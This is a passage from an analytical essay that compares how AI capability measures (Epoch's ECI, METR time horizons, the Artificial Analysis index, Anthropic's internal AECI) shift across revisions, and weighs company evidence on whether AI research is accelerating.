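Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one item, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, a flaw they admit.

For example, suppose a model's mathematics score implies an ECI of 160, its software score implies 150, and the two benchmarks are otherwise alike. The fit puts the model at about 155. The publisher then splits the mathematics benchmark into algebra and geometry benchmarks without adding any questions, and the model does equally well on both. Two of its three scores now imply 160, so its ECI rises to about 157, an increase equal to about six weeks of frontier progress.

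The Bayesian fit should solve part of this problem, because it gives noisier benchmarks less weight. If the only noise were luck on individual questions, splitting a benchmark in half would make no difference, because each half would have twice the variance and so half the weight. But a model can also be better at mathematics than its general ability would suggest. Both halves of a mathematics benchmark then overstate its general ability, and because the fit treats them as independent evidence, the same strength is counted twice.

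Benchmark creators often publish their questions in tiers or subsets, so the choice of whether to count one as a separate benchmark comes up whenever the pool grows. Epoch AI's data already include FrontierMath's hardest tier as a separate benchmark. Including it is easy to defend because it is much harder than the rest and separates different models, but it also gives research mathematics more influence on the index.

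METR has a partial safeguard against the same problem. As Nguyen and Fithian describe, it weights each family of related tasks by the square root of the family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Adding tasks to a family still increases its influence, but by less than if every task counted equally.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR published old and new estimates for seven models when it released TH1.1 in January 2026. The horizons are in minutes.

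| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models kept their order, though the two versions of GPT-4 are now almost level. The old models' horizons fell and the recent ones' rose, which made the trend steeper:

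| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is nearly the same in both columns, partly because both use the TH1 figures for pre-2023 models. In the second row, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year.

METR fitted the two columns to slightly different sets of models, so some of the change might come from the models rather than the tasks. Comparing the same two models on both suites removes that possibility. The horizons of the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, imply a doubling time of 6.2 months on TH1 and 4.9 months on TH1.1, again a fall of 21%. So the revision can account for the whole change. But between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months apart, the revision raised the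 implied doubling time from 4.3 months to 5.0.

METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested three models on both suites with both programs, which helps separate the effect of changing the software from the effect of changing the suite. The horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | TH1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Vivaria | TH1.1, Inspect |
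|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance in the runs. The figures for o3 support this, since the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. The figures for GPT-4o are less clear, because changing the software on the old tasks lowered its horizon about as much as changing the tasks on the old software. METR tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both programs with the old tasks only, and its horizon rose by a third, from 122 minutes to 164, even though neither the model nor the tasks had changed.

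METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is only limited reassurance, as METR partly acknowledges, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. The suite kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, 102 of them unrevised, so the two sets of estimates should have differed by less than the intervals allow.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* interpreted the release as showing that AI was improving about twice as fast as METR had thought, with a doubling time of about three and a half months instead of seven. Most of that difference comes from measuring the trend over different years. Even on TH1, the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days for models since 2019. The new tasks shortened it from 109 days to 89, about a quarter of the total change on a logarithmic scale. The post also dates the estimates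 a year too late. METR's announcement gives a doubling time of about four months for models since 2023, not 2024, and about three months for models since 2024, not 2025.

### A correction without new tasks

METR's results can also change when it revises only its analysis. On 3 March 2026, it fixed a mistake in its regularisation penalty. METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

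Aigazine reported a first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Two days after the fix, Cotra put it at about 12 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes in January to 293 in the figures Lewis used in August, and METR lists no other correction in between. The ratio of the newer model's horizon to the older one's therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.5. Opus 4.6's estimate probably fell proportionally more because too strong a penalty makes the fitted curve too shallow, which lengthens the horizon most when a model passes nearly all the tasks.

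The trend seems to depend more on the choice of tasks than on the treatment of human times. Moving to TH1.1 changed the doubling time more than twice as much as any variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis did.

### The same unit on a different suite

An hour of human time means the same thing in every suite, but a model's horizon in hours depends on which tasks the suite contains. Nguyen and Fithian define p(t) as a model's average chance of success on tasks that take a person time t, when tasks are drawn at random from some distribution 𝒟. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.5. A new suite represents a new 𝒟, so both p(t) and the horizon can change.

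Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours on tidy programming tasks, with a slope of 0.6. It passes only 20% of messier two-hour tasks, so its horizon on messier tasks is 24 minutes. In a suite with equal numbers of both kinds at every length, its horizon would be the geometric mean of the two, or 54 minutes. All three figures are correct because each applies to a different set of tasks.

Adding the messier tasks would not change the doubling time if they cut every model's horizon by the same factor, but it would if newer models handled messiness better or worse than older ones. METR thinks something similar happened with TH1.1, whose new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria, and still considers the new suite an improvement.

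TH2 changes the task distribution more than TH1.1 did. TH1.1 drew all its new tasks from a collection METR was already using, whereas TH2 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. The reported doubling time on TH2 is 3.6 months, which lies between TH1.1's 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The change of suite may still have affected the result, because harder tasks and faster progress among new models could offset each other.

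The best-known TH2 figure, a work week (40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra, has no TH1.1 counterpart, so it can't show whether the new tasks lengthen or shorten measured horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026, and Astra came out seven months later. Combining these two figures gives a doubling time of 4 months. But if Opus 4.6 would have scored 8 hours on TH2, the true doubling time is 3 months, and if it would have scored 18 hours, it is 6 months. A shift of that size is quite possible, because GPT-5's horizon changed by a factor of 1.55 in the much smaller revision from TH1 to TH1.1. The safest way to estimate the growth that Kinniment and colleagues measured is to use only models tested on TH2.

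### Versions of the Intelligence Index

A weighted average doesn't adjust for the estimated difficulty of each test, so replacing one test with another can change models' scores. Suppose an index replaces GPQA Diamond with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and gives the new test the same 10% weight. Based on the scores in OpenAI's September launch table, GPT-6 Astra's index score would fall by 3.8 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 7.6.

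Artificial Analysis has made many such replacements, which is why the top score fell between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the later model is much stronger. The latest major version is 5, followed by the minor revision 5.0.1.

GPT-6 Astra fell from 61.2 in September to 57 on version 5. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 65.7 to below Astra's score, a drop of more than eight points if both sets of scores used the same settings.

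The tests inside the index have versions too. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers the company's six specialised indexes, lists AA-Briefcase v1.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, among others. Revising one test can affect some indexes far more than others. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the main index and 45% of the legal one. If a stricter version lowered all of a model's results on that test by ten points, its score would fall by 1.5 points on the main index and 4.5 on the legal one.

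### Joining an old series to a new one

The three measures differ in what survives a revision:

| Revision | Rank | Slope of the trend | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI refit | Shifts of a few places | Fairly stable, to within about a fifth | Usually moves by a point or so |
| TH1 to TH1.1 | Unchanged for seven models | Doubling time since 2023 fell by 21% | Moved by −57% to +55% |
| New version of the Intelligence Index | Can reverse, even among leading models | Lost unless the company re-scores older models | Can fall by several points |

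Mixing two versions can make a gain look much larger than it was. Comparing o3's horizon on TH1 (94 minutes) with GPT-5's on TH1.1 (214 minutes) would suggest that horizons grew 2.3-fold in four months. The growth was 1.5-fold on TH1 and 1.8-fold on TH1.1.

Researchers can use models measured on both versions to rescale the older series, but only if those models' results all shift by about the same factor. In the move to TH1.1, the time horizons of the five models from 2025 rose 23% on average. Applying the same increase to the first GPT-4 would give it a horizon of 6.6 minutes, almost twice METR's new estimate of 3.5 minutes.

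A trend is safer when all its scores come from a single version. For the ECI, that means using one download, with the same anchors and fitting method, since scores copied from news reports may come from different refits. For time horizons, a user should check the task suite, the years of the models included, and whether the figures date from before or after the March 2026 correction. For the Intelligence Index, the user needs the version number and a list of the older models that Artificial Analysis re-scored.

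If a time-horizon series has to switch from one task suite to another, Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty for AI against human time is a useful check. If the new tasks are harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length, the two sets of horizons describe different work, and a jump at the switch may come from the change of tasks rather than from the models.

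## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies have two kinds of evidence that outsiders lack: scores for models that are still months from release, and records of how AI agents do on their own staff's work. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some of this evidence. The scores help show whether progress sped up again after 2025, and the work records provide a check on time horizons that doesn't depend on a task suite.

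### Anthropic's version of the ECI

Anthropic applies the stitching method of Ho and colleagues to its own data and calls the result the AECI. It introduced the index in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of that card, Anthropic fitted the index to data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public dataset.

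Few models and few tests appear in both the internal and the public data, so the link between them is weak. An error in that link would move all the internal benchmarks up or down together relative to the public ones. This would hardly change comparisons between Claude models that took the same internal tests, but it could make comparisons with public scores quite inaccurate.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published AECI scores for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The values below come from a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

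| Model | Public ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 (September 2026) | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 (November 2026) | 179.4 |

The public index and the AECI nearly agree on the older models, probably because both include the same public results. On Anthropic's newest models they differ by 5 to 11 points. The step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is 10 points on the public index and about 5 on the AECI, though the two public scores come from different refits of the index.

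Anthropic also tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. GPT-6.2 Astra's AECI of 176.4 is three points below Fable 5.2's, but the set-ups are unequal, so the gap doesn't show which model is stronger. A formula fitted to public scores can't be relied on to convert an AECI score into a time horizon.

### Slopes before and after a chosen model

Anthropic uses the AECI to test for acceleration. It splits the frontier's history at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means the trend has bent upwards. When Anthropic added Mythos Preview, the answer depended heavily on where it put the break:

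| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last row is based on little more than two models released two months apart. Its slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to a gain of about 11 points over those two months. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

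A LessWrong post, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 87. The post describes the jump as probably an outlier. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later with a reported horizon of less than half of those 87 hours, though it was measured on a different task suite.

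Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and gave no sign of a faster trend. Its system card, as quoted in the post's comments, places it 1.0 point above a line rising 13.6 points a year, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. That put Opus 4.7 about one month ahead of the line and Mythos Preview about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 didn't count in the slope test because it didn't set a record.

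Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers. The post suggests that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model than Opus, in which case the gain might not be repeated. Later scores make a one-time gain less likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an AECI of 140.5 in February 2025. At 15.5 points a year, scores would have reached 167 by November 2026, but Fable 5.2 scored 179.4.

The author also worried that Anthropic might optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. A company that uses a test to guide its research will tend to improve on that test, even if it never trains on the questions. Outsiders cannot measure this effect without access to the benchmarks.

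### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

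METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Most of the earlier period came after growth in the public ECI sped up in April 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Under other reasonable analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the Claude-only estimate more trustworthy.

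Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

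Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted non-public information, as it had the right to do. METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help Anthropic's competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. It also acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. METR's independence makes it less likely that Anthropic chose the conclusion, but it doesn't replace evidence that other researchers could reanalyse.

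The finding has nevertheless had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define as a system so useful that a company would rather give up its human researchers than do without AI. They name METR's assessment as their biggest single source of evidence.

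Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its pace of progress. Fast progress impresses customers and investors, but the company's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

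### Pretraining loss and the index

Kaplan's data allow a partial check of the AECI against pretraining loss, which doesn't rely on benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. It has no set of correct answers to master and is less prone to saturation than a benchmark, but it doesn't reflect anything the model learns during reinforcement learning.

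| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses can't be compared, because each measures loss on its own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

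From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan uses these cases to argue against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies should pace their work by agreeing on limits based partly on loss. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

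The same figures help explain the speed-up seen publicly in 2024. Scores rose quickly then among models whose ability to predict text had barely changed, so most of the gains came from later training or longer thinking. This fits Epoch AI's account of reasoning models, as well as the worry that the gains were concentrated in work that a computer can check.

Progress in 2026 looks different because pretraining loss also began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Better base models should help with a wider range of tasks than reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does, so the faster fall is some evidence that recent gains are broader than those of 2024. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from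 its own codebase, which isn't a broad sample either.

The ECI sped up by much less than a factor of seven. This is an example of Lewis's objection, since both measures show a speed-up but give very different sizes for it.

For Anthropic, the answer depends on whether unreleased models count. These are the rates implied by the scores that 机器之心 reports:

| Models compared | Fall in loss per year | Rise in AECI per year |
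|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 (February 2025 to November 2026) | 0.025 | 23 points |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (June to November 2026) | 0.031 | 23 points |
| Internal models (August to November 2026) | 0.05 | 42 points |

The released models were already improving faster than before, and they show no further acceleration during 2026. The internal models improved almost twice as fast, but there are only three of them, and Anthropic gave only the month for each. If the first and last were four months apart instead of three, the rise would be 32 points a year.

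Comparing a released model with an internal one exaggerates the pace further. From Fable 5 in June to the internal model in November, the AECI rose 16.4 points, a rate of 39 points a year. But the June date is when Fable 5 was released, while the November date doesn't include the wait before release. If Anthropic finished Fable 5 two months before releasing it, the true rate was 28 points a year.

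The November internal model scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At 15 to 29 points a year, that gap is three to five and a half months of progress. Kaplan confirms that Anthropic was already using this model internally, so public indices lag at least that far behind the models companies are using.

Kaplan would include a general index such as the ECI among the measures that companies use to pace development. A company near a limit would then want its models to look weaker. Kaplan argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the end of pretraining, and that customers would never notice. To lower an index score, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport results. This argument is strongest for a public index. With an internal index, the company controls the benchmarks, so outsiders would need access to them before they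 could rely on the score.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

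This needn't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not. Both companies had a model that scored above their trend line, and both attributed the gain to something other than AI. Anthropic's slope test gave a ratio of between 1.9 and 4.3 for its model, while Google described its trend as steady. A single record score could be a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend, and researchers need scores from later models to tell which.

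Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI now does work that people used to do, or if further gains are getting harder and AI help only keeps the pace constant. The company may also have sped up since October. But an interview remark about a cause is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than a series of scores, and Google has a commercial reason to praise its own tools.

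### Converted horizons and recorded work

Company work records show what agents do with real assignments, so they provide a check that no index can. In Naam's comparison, 80% time horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

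The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's figure with the converted horizon of the corresponding model. Naam also compares both companies with a reconstructed frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures in both comparisons, the model-matched horizons were about six and a half hours. That is a plausible 80% horizon on METR's kind of task, but 26.7 hours is not, so the ratios of 33 and 41 deserve more weight.

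Almost all of OpenAI's definitions differ from METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates how long each task would take a human, without timing anyone. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. Staff choose which tasks to delegate and can step in while the agent works. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

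The length of task that agents can complete depends greatly on whether they are allowed help. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's 12-minute figure is for the same company's agents at about the same date, at 80% reliability.

OpenAI published newer figures in November in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without intervention, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those shares, using each band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

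| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These implied horizons are rough, especially at 80%, which lies far below the shortest band, but they agree with Naam's figure of about 12 minutes for September. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50%, the public ECI score of GPT-6 Astra in September converts to a horizon of about 21 hours, roughly ten times the implied 2.2 hours. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the 33-fold or 41-fold gap at 80%.

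### Objections to the comparison

One of three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure to convert. The conversion is imprecise, but its typical error for a measured model is a factor of about 1.5, far too small to produce a 33-fold gap. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* also gives a large gap without relying on the ECI conversion. A better objection is that the conversion was meant to predict horizons on METR's self-contained tasks, not on a researcher's daily work. A large gap is therefore evidence against applying those horizons to that work, and it doesn't show whether the ECI ranks or spaces the models well.

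Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Naam can't test this directly because Anthropic hasn't published comparable records, and he calls the company's redactions from METR's assessment irresponsible. Anthropic has published other figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

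The AECI scores suggest that a lead by Anthropic couldn't explain much of the gap. Anthropic's best internal model was 10 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At five points per doubling, its horizon would be four times as long. Explaining the full factor of 33 would require a lead of about 25 points.

The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is the most serious for a comparison at 80%. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that lies in another team's system. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records include them. Suppose a model follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 on the tasks that are possible and always fails the rest:

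| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No task length reaches 80% |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would explain nearly all of the 33-fold gap, although the model would be no worse at the tasks a person could do. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of impossible tasks. The objection is much weaker at 50%, where the same 19% would explain less than a factor of two, leaving most of the tenfold gap unexplained.

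Other differences in the records also shorten the internal horizons. A researcher may interrupt an agent because the plan has changed, and the task then does not count as completed without help. If the estimated human times assume a colleague who knows the codebase, they will be shorter than the times of METR's contractors, who start without that knowledge. But staff presumably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to fail at, which makes the internal horizons look longer.

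Success also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A single internal time horizon therefore depends on the mix of work that staff delegate, just as METR's depends on its task suite.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon rose by only about a third in seven months, which supports the claim. But its implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months on TH2. OpenAI also says its researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each length band have also become harder, success rates will understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI could check this by giving its current agents the tasks its staff delegated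 in March.
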